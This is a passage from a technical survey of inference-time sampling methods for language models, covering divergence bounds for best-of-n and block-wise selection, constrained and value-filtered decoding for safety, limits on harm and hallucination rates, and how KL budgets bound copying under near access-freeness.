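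The best-of-n limit does not depend on the length of the response. With 64 draws, it is 4.16 nats whether the response has 20 tokens or 2,000. Under anchored decoding, the budget grows with length, so an allowance of 0.5 nats per token gives 100 nats for 200 tokens and 1,000 nats for 2,000. The best-of-n limits add up over separate responses, so m responses together have a max-divergence of at most m × ln n, even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier responses.

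As with a KL threshold, the protection this limit gives depends on the reference model, which here is the model that supplies the draws. For copyright protection, Vijayavallabh proposes drawing from a safe model, so that the probability of copying is at most n times the safe model's own. This method does not use the stronger model that anchored decoding uses, so the safe model writes every response.

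### The KL divergence of picking the highest score

When the software always picks the highest score and there are no ties, the KL divergence has a lower limit than ln n. To see why, let u be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If every individual response is very unlikely, draws from p have values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The rate at which this probability rises with u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and this is the ratio of q to p for a response at rank u. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under q:

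ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

| Draws n | Limit on max-divergence (nats) | Limit on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 3.47 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

A developer with a KL threshold for the whole response can use the formula to choose n. A threshold of 3 nats, for example, allows up to 53 draws. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats, so reaching a large divergence takes many draws. Mudgal and colleagues saw clear signs of overfitting above 10 nats, and a threshold set there would allow about 60,000 draws.

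Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Many researchers had used it as the exact value. The derivation above assumes that every response is very unlikely. When a response is common, several of the n draws may be identical, and choosing among identical responses does not change the distribution.

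Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, q approaches a sampler that always gives the better response, and its KL divergence from p rises toward ln 2, about 0.69 nats, without exceeding it. The formula gives about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising with n.

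The formula differs from the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is one in a million, the gap at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. Long, open-ended responses are usually far less likely than that. The gap becomes large when n is much greater than 1/ε, where ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response, and it then grows roughly as ln(n × ε). This can happen with short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, on a few hand-picked prompts, the formula was far too high for "What is the capital of France?" even at about 20 draws.

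The formula errs only by overestimating the divergence, so anyone who uses it to enforce a threshold will stay within that threshold. For the same reason, published comparisons that use the formula understate how much best-of-n gains for a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues propose a closer estimate that requires only n and the model's probability for the returned response. This estimate never exceeds the formula's value. Its average never fell below the true divergence in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved that this always holds.

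### What the divergence buys

Beirami and colleagues also examine the win rate, the probability that the returned response scores higher than a fresh draw from the model, with a tie counting as half. Without ties, the fresh draw and the n candidates are all equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower it, so with eight draws it is at most 89%.

A different procedure, called rewind-and-repeat, draws responses one at a time until one reaches a minimum score. If a share w of the model's responses reach that score, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average. Its KL divergence is ln(1/w), the same formula as for a sampler that bans some tokens and rescales the rest, and its win rate is 1 − w/2. To match best-of-8's win rate of 89%, w must be 2/9. Rewind-and-repeat then needs an average of 4.5 draws, compared with a fixed eight for best-of-8, but its divergence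 is higher, at 1.50 nats compared with 1.20.

It also has no fixed limit on divergence, because w depends on the prompt. If only one response in a million reaches the minimum score, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the software needs a million draws on average. If the software instead stops after at most n draws, and returns one of them when none reaches the minimum score, the ln n limit applies again.

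Exponentially tilting the distribution over whole responses gives the best possible trade-off between expected score and KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this tilt with best-of-n. The ratio of q to p is n × uⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n, which depends only on a response's rank, and e^(η × score)/Z under the tilt, which depends on the score itself. The ratios are equal for every response only if the score is a constant plus (n − 1)/η times ln u.

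A practical advantage of using ranks is that multiplying every score by ten does not change which draw has the highest score, so best-of-n and its divergence stay the same. The same change greatly alters the tilt if η is fixed, as in the earlier example of a fixed KL penalty. The disadvantage is that best-of-n treats a response that is barely better than the others the same as one that is much better.

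### Smoothing the choice

Changing n gives only coarse control over the divergence, because n must be a whole number. A smoothed version of best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(η × score). At η = 0, every draw is equally likely to be picked, so the output follows p exactly. As η increases, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a limit on its KL divergence. For scores between 0 and 1 the limit is

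ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−η)) )

With 64 draws, this bound is 0 at η = 0, 1.90 nats at η = 2 and 3.81 nats at η = 5, and approaches ln 64, or 4.16 nats, as η grows. The same expression also bounds the max-divergence. A draw is most likely to be picked when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, and its probability is then 1/(1 + (n − 1) × e^(−η)). Multiplying this probability by n, because a response could appear in any of the n positions, gives the largest possible ratio of q to p.

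If η stays fixed while n grows, the smoothed sampler approaches the exponential tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence of the tilt from the sampler shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(η/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, a function that grows exponentially. With 64 draws, the bound is 0.02 nats at η = 2 but 86 nats at η = 10, which is too large to be informative. A strong tilt puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the sampler cannot return those unless they appear among the draws.

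The paper illustrates the benefit of smoothing with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between score and divergence until n reaches about 50. The smoothed version comes close to that trade-off with far fewer draws if η is not too large.

Making the number of draws random also gives finer control. Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), samples this number from a Poisson distribution, whose average can be any positive number. Its KL divergence has an exact formula when individual responses are very unlikely, and in numerical comparisons it is very close to that of the tilt with the same expected score. Smoothing can also reduce the harm from a poor proxy score at large n, as Aminian and colleagues observed with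 a weak reward model.

### Choosing block by block

Best-of-n needs many draws when the quality of a response depends on many separate choices. Suppose a response consists of 100 fair coin tosses and its score is the number of heads. The best of 64 complete responses has about 62 heads on average. Tossing two coins at each position and keeping the better result gives an average of 75 heads. Fewer than one complete response in a million has at least 75 heads, so best-of-n would usually need millions of draws to find one.

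Mudgal and colleagues apply this idea to text by drawing n blocks of a fixed number of tokens, keeping the one that the prefix scorer rates highest, and repeating from there. When the goal was to produce longer responses, choosing among six blocks at a time gave about the same length and estimated KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete responses. The user can also start reading once the first block is chosen, instead of waiting for complete responses to finish.

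Each block adds its own divergence. If a response has at most B blocks, its probability is at most nᴮ times the model's, so the max-divergence is at most B × ln n. For a 200-token response, twenty 10-token blocks with 64 draws each give a limit of 83.2 nats, compared with 4.16 nats for a single choice among 64 complete responses. If the software always picks the highest score, the limit on the KL divergence falls from 83.2 to 63.5 nats. The limit again grows with response length, but longer blocks slow this growth.

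In Mudgal and colleagues' tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, shorter blocks also generally lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence. Selecting block by block performed worse than best-of-n over complete responses in these tests, perhaps again partly because of the prefix scorer's lower accuracy.

### Why the guarantee fails inside a block

A guarantee for a complete block does not carry over to part of the block. Even when each block is chosen from n draws, the next few tokens after certain text can be more than n times as probable as under the model. Vijayavallabh gives an example with two draws and a block of two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The rule returns 11 if either draw is 11. Otherwise it returns 00 if either draw is 00, and it returns 10 only if both draws are 10.

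| Output | Probability under the model | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.999999 | 0.999999998 |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |
| 11 | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |

By the union bound, no output has become more than twice as probable. But when the first token is 1, the probability that the second is also 1 has risen nearly 1,000-fold, from 0.001 under the model to about 0.9995 after selection.

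The ratio is large because selection makes a first token of 1 about 500 times rarer. Selection almost eliminates 10, so the few remaining outputs that begin with 1 are nearly all 11. Making 11 rarer relative to 10 under the model can raise the ratio without limit. The same problem affects best-of-n over complete responses, because the ln n bound applies to the probability of the whole text, not to the probability of its second half given its first.

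An earlier draft of Vijayavallabh's paper contained this mistake and would have allowed a factor of at most 4 in the example. A reviewer found the counterexample. The corrected guarantee conditions only on the text before the block in which the span starts, and it adds ln n to the limit for every block the span touches. With 10-token blocks and 64 draws, a 50-token span can touch six blocks, which gives a limit of 24.95 nats. If the span begins at the start of a block, it touches five, and the limit is 20.8 nats.

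The guarantee also requires the software to draw new candidates for every block. Suppose it instead draws continuations two blocks long, chooses one because of how it ends, and reuses the second half as the next block. That second half is not a fresh draw from the model, and its probability given the preceding text can rise by much more than a factor of n.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Vijayavallabh tested selection with Comma 7B, the larger of the two safe models that He and colleagues used for anchored decoding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model alone answered 32.0% correctly. With 32 draws and a majority vote on the final answer, it answered 54.6% correctly. The software returns one of the draws that gave the most common answer, so the max-divergence is at most ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Voting needs no scoring model, and it raised accuracy by 3.4 times the largest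 gain from a reward model that scored each draw separately. Voting also improved accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

On a server that runs only the safe model, drawing 64 responses takes 21.8 times as much computation as generating one response with anchored decoding. Scoring takes only about 9% of the running time, so the main way to reduce computation is to draw fewer responses. Drawing only two takes somewhat less computation than anchored decoding, but a language model judging the outputs preferred the ones from anchored decoding.

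Selection can still be faster for an individual user, because a server can generate all 64 draws in parallel and doesn't need to run the large base model. With TinyComma as the safe model, selection took 0.22 times as long per request as anchored decoding with Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.51 times as long as with Llama 3.1 8B. Selection therefore suits a service that needs quick responses and has spare computing capacity, but not one that needs to answer as many requests as possible on the same hardware.

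Drawing more responses helps only if the sampled model sometimes answers correctly. If 1% of its responses are correct, 64 draws have a 47% chance of including at least one correct answer. If one in a million is correct, the chance is about 0.006%. The selection method must then identify a correct answer. A majority vote usually fails if a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one, and a reward model can fail even when good candidates are available. In a test of factual biographies, selection among 64 draws left the share of accurate claims at 4.2%, the same as for the safe model alone, although choosing the most accurate draw for each person would have raised the average to about 50%.

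Selecting among a model's responses cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. On TriviaQA, selection with a reward model answered 19.0% of questions correctly, even with 11.5 times the computation of anchored decoding. Anchored decoding reached 61.8%, but only with an allowance of 20 nats per token, which let it use the stronger base model's distribution unchanged.

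## Fixing the failure rate and minimising the divergence

A KL threshold limits how far a sampler may move from the base model, and its failure rate follows from that limit. A developer who cannot accept failures above a certain rate can instead fix that maximum and choose the sampler q with the smallest KL(q||p) among those that meet it, with no limit on the divergence set in advance. The reference p is the base model, which the developer trusts for its quality.

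### What it costs to exclude every failure

Suppose a checker marks each complete response as a pass or a fail, and the base model fails with probability f on a given prompt. Deleting the failing responses and rescaling the rest gives the filtered distribution, g. Its KL divergence from the base model is −ln(1 − f), which is minus the log of the remaining probability, as with banned tokens.

No sampler that always passes can be closer to the base model, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. For any such q, the log-ratio of q to p is the log-ratio of q to g plus that of g to p, and the second part is the same for every response. Averaging over q gives

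KL(q||p) = KL(q||g) − ln(1 − f)

The first term is zero only when q is the filtered distribution itself.

| Base model's failure rate f | Cost of excluding all failures (nats) | Average draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,000 |

These divergences are for a whole response, whatever its length. At a failure rate of 5%, removing every failure produces about as much divergence as changing a single even choice between two tokens to a 66–34 one. Safety therefore requires little divergence when the base model is already safe most of the time, but much more when it nearly always fails, because the sampler is then restricted to a small share of the responses the model would have written.

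The failure rate in the formula is for a single prompt, and an average over prompts can hide large differences. If a model fails 5% of the time on every prompt, excluding failures requires a divergence of 0.051 nats on each. If it fails 99% of the time on one prompt in twenty and never on the others, its overall failure rate is almost the same, but the average divergence rises to 0.23 nats. The divergence is 4.6 nats on each prompt where the model fails and zero on the rest.

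Filtering also keeps the relative probabilities of the responses that pass. Kim and colleagues give the example of two passing sentences, one saying that people first cultivated potatoes in South America and the other saying Africa. If the first is 100 times as likely as the second under the base model, it is still 100 times as likely after filtering.

A developer who can tolerate some failures pays less. To bring the failure rate from f down to δ, the cheapest sampler multiplies the probability of every passing response by one factor and that of every failing response by another. Its divergence is

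δ × ln(δ/f) + (1 − δ) × ln( (1 − δ)/(1 − f) )

Lowering the failure rate from 5% to 1% requires a divergence of 0.025 nats, about half of what eliminating failures requires. Lowering it from 99% to 5% requires 4.2 nats, compared with 4.6 to eliminate failures, so tolerating a few failures reduces the divergence only slightly when the base model fails very often.

### Why the exact solution is hard to generate token by token

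Rewind-and-repeat, which here draws complete responses until one passes, samples from the filtered distribution exactly, but at a failure rate of 99% it needs 100 draws on average. A sampler that steered clear of failures while writing would need only one. The probabilities it would have to use are easy to state:

g(next token | text so far) = p(next token | text so far) × (chance of passing after the token) / (chance of passing before it)

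Both chances are calculated on the assumption that the base model writes the rest of the response. Computing them exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible endings.

Kim and colleagues prove that no general shortcut exists, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. In their proof, a base model writes down a hard puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and a checker accepts only correct guesses, so the filtered distribution contains only solvable puzzles. A fast model that reproduced this distribution token by token would give a puzzle nonzero probability exactly when it was solvable. Anyone could then use the model to tell quickly whether a puzzle was solvable, without first finding a solution.

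The theorem concerns the worst case, and some requirements are easy. If a response must begin with a given phrase, the software can supply the phrase and let the base model continue. Banning even one word is harder. If the word is "malaria", the filtered distribution gives a lower probability to the opening "Mosquitoes raise the risk of", because "malaria" is likely to come next. A sampler that only blocks the word when it comes up writes that opening as often as the base model does, and then has to finish the sentence some other way.

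### How masking distorts the valid responses

Developers usually enforce a hard requirement by token masking, which bans rule-breaking tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This changes each next-token distribution as little as possible, but it doesn't minimise the change to the distribution of whole responses.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a shop that asks a model to recommend a product from its catalogue to a user who wants soccer shoes. The model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and would then nearly always write "shoes", but the shop sells only used soccer shoes. Masking therefore blocks "shoes" after "soccer" and leaves only "gloves".

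| Response | Base model | Filtered distribution | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| soccer gloves | 6% | 14.2% | 60% |
| used soccer shoes | 32.4% | 76.4% | 36% |
| used shirts | 4% | 9.4% | 4% |
| products not in the catalogue | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

The used shoes are more than five times as likely as the gloves under the base model, yet masking produces the gloves most often. Masking's KL divergence from the base model is 1.42 nats, compared with 0.86 for the filtered distribution. Masking doesn't change the probabilities of the first token, since both "soccer" and "used" can begin a valid product, but it adds 2.3 nats whenever it forces "gloves" after "soccer". The filtered distribution diverges earlier but less overall, because it makes "soccer" less likely as the first word.

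Ye and colleagues also prove that for any failure rate f, there is a model and a list of valid responses for which the distortion is at least proportional to −ln(1 − f). The theorem shows only that such cases exist, although they describe the bias as universal. Masking causes no distortion if the forbidden tokens take the same share of probability whatever the model has already written.

The effect of masking can be corrected using Z, the total probability that the base model gave to the permitted tokens at each step. A lower Z means that masking changed the model's probabilities more. Ye and colleagues multiply the Z values along the response and accept the finished response with a probability equal to the product. In the example, this probability is 0.1 for the gloves, 0.9 for the used shoes and 1 for the shirts. Masking produces the gloves 60% of the time and the software accepts 10% of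 those, which restores the base model's 6%. The used shoes and shirts also return to their original probabilities, so the accepted responses follow the filtered distribution exactly.

This takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average, the same as drawing from the base model until an output passes. Here, though, every attempt is valid, so the software can stop after a fixed number of rejections, generate a fresh batch and pick one output at random, with probability proportional to its product. The remaining distortion shrinks to zero as the permitted number of attempts grows.

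*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) uses Z while the response is still being written. If no word may exceed five letters, a model can write "the cost of a 30-year fixed mortg" and have no sensible way to continue. Z drops sharply at such a dead end. The method writes several responses in parallel and uses Z as a weight, so that it tends to abandon the stuck ones and copy the promising ones. To avoid checking the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, it checks only the tokens it draws from the model. It never draws the same rejected token twice, and it estimates Z from the rejections.

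### GUARD: training a better starting point

When passing responses are very rare, these methods all waste most of their computation. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, first trains a second model, the proposal, to imitate the filtered distribution. It then draws complete responses from the proposal until one passes. The checker guarantees that every output passes, and training the proposal reduces the number of draws needed.

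The output no longer follows the filtered distribution exactly, because the proposal is an imperfect copy. Kim and colleagues show how the imperfection divides up:

KL(g||proposal) = KL(g||output) − ln(acceptance rate)

The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after rejection, and the second measures the wasted draws. Neither term can be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on each, and training that reduces it lowers that bound. When the base model is the proposal, the distortion is zero and the divergence comes entirely from wasted draws.

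In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". It did so in 0.23% of its responses, or one in 435, so the filtered distribution has a KL divergence of 6.1 nats from the original model. Samples from the trained proposal passed 41.6% of the time, or about once in 2.4 draws. In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2 had to give stories with gloomy openings a very positive last sentence, and training a proposal raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Training the first proposal took 800,000 sampled responses. It saves about 433 draws per output, so it recoups those samples after about 1,850 outputs, not counting the compute used to update the weights.

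Prompting the model to include the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate greatly, without any training, but the results were much further from the filtered distribution. The prompted model tended to put the word near the start, and its responses were more alike. Similarity was measured by how many five-word sequences a response shares with others from the same sampler. The filtered distribution scored 0.032, GUARD with a trained proposal 0.040 and GUARD with prompting alone 0.156. All three pass the checker every time, so the pass rate does not measure this loss of variety. The prompt was still a useful starting point for training because it produced enough passing responses to learn from.

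GUARD needs a proposal trained for each requirement, so it loses one advantage of changing only the sampling. Its guarantee is also only as reliable as its checker. Kim and colleagues suggest using it to prevent harmful output, but they tested it only on the required-word and happy-ending tasks, where software can check the output far more easily than it can check for harm.

### Value-filtered decoding

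Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, predict safety at every token instead of using a checker on the finished response. As in controlled decoding, the value of a partial response is the probability that it will end up safe if the base model writes the remainder. Their sampler removes every token whose value is below a cut-off c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is also token masking, but it blocks tokens based on how likely they are to lead to an unsafe response.

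The requirement applies to each token separately, which makes it much stricter than a requirement on the average. In the earlier three-token example, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Raising the mean score from 0.48 to 0.5 takes only a slight exponential tilt, with a divergence of 0.0017 nats. Requiring every token to score at least 0.5 eliminates the first token and raises the divergence to 0.92 nats. But when all the likely tokens score above the cut-off, the filter changes almost nothing, even if their scores differ.

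If the values are exact, the filter can only make responses safer on average. Removing tokens below the cut-off raises the mean token value, as long as the value of the text so far is above the cut-off, and the same then holds at every later token. After the first token is chosen, the probability of a safe ending never falls below c.

The filter can still interrupt a response that would have turned out fine. A story may pass through an alarming sentence on its way to a harmless end. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. For a prompt on which the base model fails with probability f, the share of its safe responses whose value ever dips below c is at most

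c/(1 − c) × f/(1 − f)

The proof tracks the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start as the response grows. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability of the text so far among failing responses divided by its probability among safe ones. Averaged over safe responses, the ratio stays at 1 however many tokens the model has written. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches a level L with probability at most 1/L. The value falls below c only when the ratio exceeds (1 − c)/c × (1 − f)/f, so the probability that this ever happens in a safe response is at most c/(1 − c) × f/(1 − f).

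With a cut-off of 0.5 and a failure rate of 5%, the filter disturbs at most 5.3% of safe responses. If the failure rate is 50%, the same cut-off gives a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing, and a cut-off of 0.2 gives a limit of 25%. The guarantee is therefore strongest, and the KL divergence smallest, when the base model needs the least correction.

The exact values are unknown in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate them from the base model's activations, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. Because the bound no longer holds for estimates, they used held-out safe responses to set a cut-off at which the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of safe responses. The software draws a token and keeps it if its estimated value is high enough. Otherwise it draws 39 more and takes the first that qualifies. If none does, it takes the token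 with the highest estimated value.

An error in a token's estimated value affects the filter only if it moves the token across the cut-off. Under a tilt of strength λ, errors of up to 0.1 can shift as much as 10% of the probability at λ = 2 and 46% at λ = 10. Errors shift more probability under the filter than under the tilt when many likely tokens have values close to the cut-off.

### How well the filter worked

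Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three sets of prompts, many of which invite harmful answers. A language model judged whether each response was harmless, and the researchers agreed with it on 256 of the 280 examples they checked.

| Prompts | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 |
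| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 |

The gains over the base model are clear, but the comparison with controlled decoding is less so. The researchers chose the settings to make the two methods' safety requirements similar, which put controlled decoding at the weakest of the five strengths they tried. The filter's settings allowed it to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses on the three sets. Stricter limits on disturbance gave smaller gains:

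| Permitted share of safe responses disturbed | Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.865 |
| 25% | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| 45% | 0.935 | 0.90 |
| 65% | 0.96 | 0.925 |
| 85% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03, so at 5% the filter made no detectable difference. A cut-off low enough to keep nearly all the safe responses was apparently too low to catch many harmful ones. A better value estimate would reduce this trade-off. At 85% on HH-RLHF, the software had to use a token below the cut-off in about 68% of cases, so the filter often did not enforce the cut-off.

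Across the full range of settings, the filtered responses stayed closer to the base model's than those of any other method tested, for a given level of harmlessness. The researchers measured closeness by comparing each response's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with that of the base model's response to the same prompt. This is a reasonable test of whether a user would get much the same answer, but it does not measure KL divergence. Two samplers could produce similar embeddings while differing a good deal in how often they produce rare outputs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in helpfulness at a given level of harmlessness.

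Filtering can make individual responses worse, since the theorem guarantees an improvement only on average and only with exact values. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested safer interests, but the filtered version began to describe one.

### A limit on expected harm

Excluding every failure may require too much divergence from the original model, or be impossible without a reliable checker. A developer can instead limit the amount of harm or error, and it matters a great deal whether the limit applies to the average across prompts or to each prompt separately. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving a false answer on a tenth of its prompts and no chance on the rest. Its average rate is 4%, so it meets a limit of 5% across all prompts. If the same limit applied to each prompt, the model would exceed it on a tenth of them.

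Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the first kind of limit. One model scores each response for helpfulness (the reward) and another scores it for harmfulness. They seek the sampler that maximises average reward minus a KL penalty while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below τ. If all rewards were equal, this would mean meeting the limit with the least divergence.

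The solution is a tilt of the base model towards responses with a high value of

reward − λ × cost

where λ is the price of harm. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so a program can find the right value with the same kind of search as for the strength η. It draws several responses from the base model for each of a small set of calibration prompts, and for each λ it simply reweights them. The result is one number, which the developer can build into the score that an existing decoding method already uses.

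The calculation assumes that scores stay within fixed bounds, that some sampler can get below the limit, and that the calibration prompts resemble the prompts seen in use. It is exact for a sampler that draws whole responses from the tilted distribution. Chittepu and colleagues extend this interpretation to best-of-n, which only approximates the tilt. For methods that work token by token, they regard λ as a well-founded rule of thumb.

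They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is very loose. With scores between −1 and 1, a KL penalty of 1 and a search up to λ = 2, one of its error terms is about 82,000 divided by the square root of the number of responses per prompt. Getting this term below 1 would take nearly seven billion responses per prompt. The experiments are better evidence that a small calibration set is enough.

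In those experiments, best-of-n exceeded the cost limit when λ was below the calibrated value, and met the limit but was less helpful when λ was above it. For Llama 3.2 3B the calibrated value was 0.6. When separate reward and cost models scored responses to 1,024 test prompts, best-of-n at 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods, though a method that retrains the model did better. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, best-of-n scored about the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2, so the evidence that λ makes best-of-n safer comes only from models of the kind the method relies on. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That may explain why GPT's ratings barely changed with λ.

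A limit on average cost can also miss rare disasters. One response in 10,000 with a cost of 100 adds the same amount to the average as one in 100 with a cost of 1. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, also begin by setting a limit on average risk. Their decoder backs up and rewrites a claim when a guard model flags it, and they use a statistical test on calibration prompts to select settings that keep the risk under the limit. With a limit of 10%, the risk measured by the guard model stayed below it in all the settings they tested.

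### A limit on the probability of hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the probability of hallucination separately for each input. The method tests whether the unmodified model hallucinates on the input at a rate of at most ε. If the test fails, the system gives no answer. Because the method does not change the model's probabilities, the KL divergence from the base model is zero when the system answers, but some questions go unanswered.

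The software draws responses one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or not. After n draws, the true rate lies within

√( ln( 2 × log₂(2n) / δ ) / (2n) )

of the observed rate. With probability at least 1 − δ this holds for every n at once, so the software may stop whenever it likes. If even the top of the range is within ε, it returns the next response it draws. If the bottom of the range is above ε, or the draws run out, it abstains.

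The guarantee requires independent draws and a verifier that recognises hallucinations. Mohandas used automatic verification in the tests and calls this an important limitation, since a verifier can misjudge open-ended answers. Even if both conditions hold, with δ = 0.05 the system has up to a 5% chance of answering each input that exceeds the limit. If it receives 1,000 such inputs and only ten within the limit, as many as 50 of the roughly 60 it answers could be over the limit.

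Mohandas tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B with ε = 0.4, δ = 0.05 and at most 40 draws. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier flagged none of its answers as hallucinations. However, the reported draw counts do not fit the published formula. At these settings, accepting an input takes at least 17 valid draws in a row, but easy questions averaged 9.3 draws. Rejecting an input takes at least seven draws, but hard questions averaged 6.1. The software seems to have used a less demanding rule, so these results do not test the stated guarantee.

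A limit of 0.4 is also permissive, since it accepts questions that the model gets wrong two times in five. Under the same formula, certifying a failure rate of 5% would take about 1,200 valid draws in a row, and 1% would take about 32,000. The choice of bound accounts for much of this large number of draws. A test with the number of draws fixed in advance would need only 59, all valid, to certify 5% with the same confidence, but it could not stop early on a hopeless question.

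## What a KL budget rules out

The methods in the last section fix a failure rate and accept whatever divergence results. Copyright methods such as anchored decoding instead fix a budget for KL divergence from a safe model. A proof must then show how this budget limits how often the sampler copies.

### Near access-freeness

In the United States and many other countries, a copyright holder who alleges copying must show that the other party had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright. Vyas and colleagues based near access-freeness on this rule. They pair each protected work with a safe model trained without access to it. A sampler is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from that work's safe model is at most k. The divergence can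 be KL or max-divergence. Each work can have its own safe model, retrained with only that work left out, or all the works can share one model trained on none of them, as in anchored decoding.

A safe model should reproduce a long passage only by accident, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the passage's length. A sampler that stays close to the safe model should then rarely reproduce the passage either. The exception is when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to print it. The safe model then copies the passage too, so the sampler can copy it and still meet the criterion. Vyas and colleagues accept this, comparing it to pasting a text into a word processor.

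Some legal scholars reject the criterion. Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* cites an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that people who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The proofs below bound the probability of copying but do not settle whether a court would find infringement.

### From a budget to a probability

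Let P be the probability of some event under the safe model, such as the response containing a particular passage, and let a be its probability under the sampler q. With max-divergence the limit is immediate, since no event can become more than eᴷ times as probable:

a ≤ eᴷ × P

With KL, the argument starts by recording only whether the event happened. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two samplers equals the divergence between these yes/no records plus the average divergence that remains once the answer is known. The remainder is never negative, so

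a × ln(a/P) + (1 − a) × ln( (1 − a)/(1 − P) ) ≤ K

This is the same expression as the KL divergence needed to lower a failure rate from f to δ, except that here the rate goes up. The left-hand side grows as a rises above P, so the largest permitted a makes it equal K. A sampler can reach that value by producing the event with probability a and keeping the safe model's relative probabilities both among outputs in the event and among those outside it.

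An event with a surprisal of 10 nats under the safe model has a probability P of about 0.000045. A max-divergence budget of 5 nats lets that probability rise to at most e⁵ × e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0067, while a KL budget of 5 nats lets it rise to about 0.57. At 0.57, the log-ratio is 9.4 when the event happens and −0.8 when it does not, which averages to 5. A KL budget of half the event's surprisal therefore lets the event happen more than half the time.

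For an event with surprisal S, the left-hand side is at least a × S − ln 2, because the entropy of a yes/no outcome is at most ln 2. The KL limit is therefore at most (K + ln 2)/S. For large surprisals it is close to K/S, so halving the budget roughly halves the limit. Under max-divergence, each nat removed from the budget divides the limit by about 2.7.

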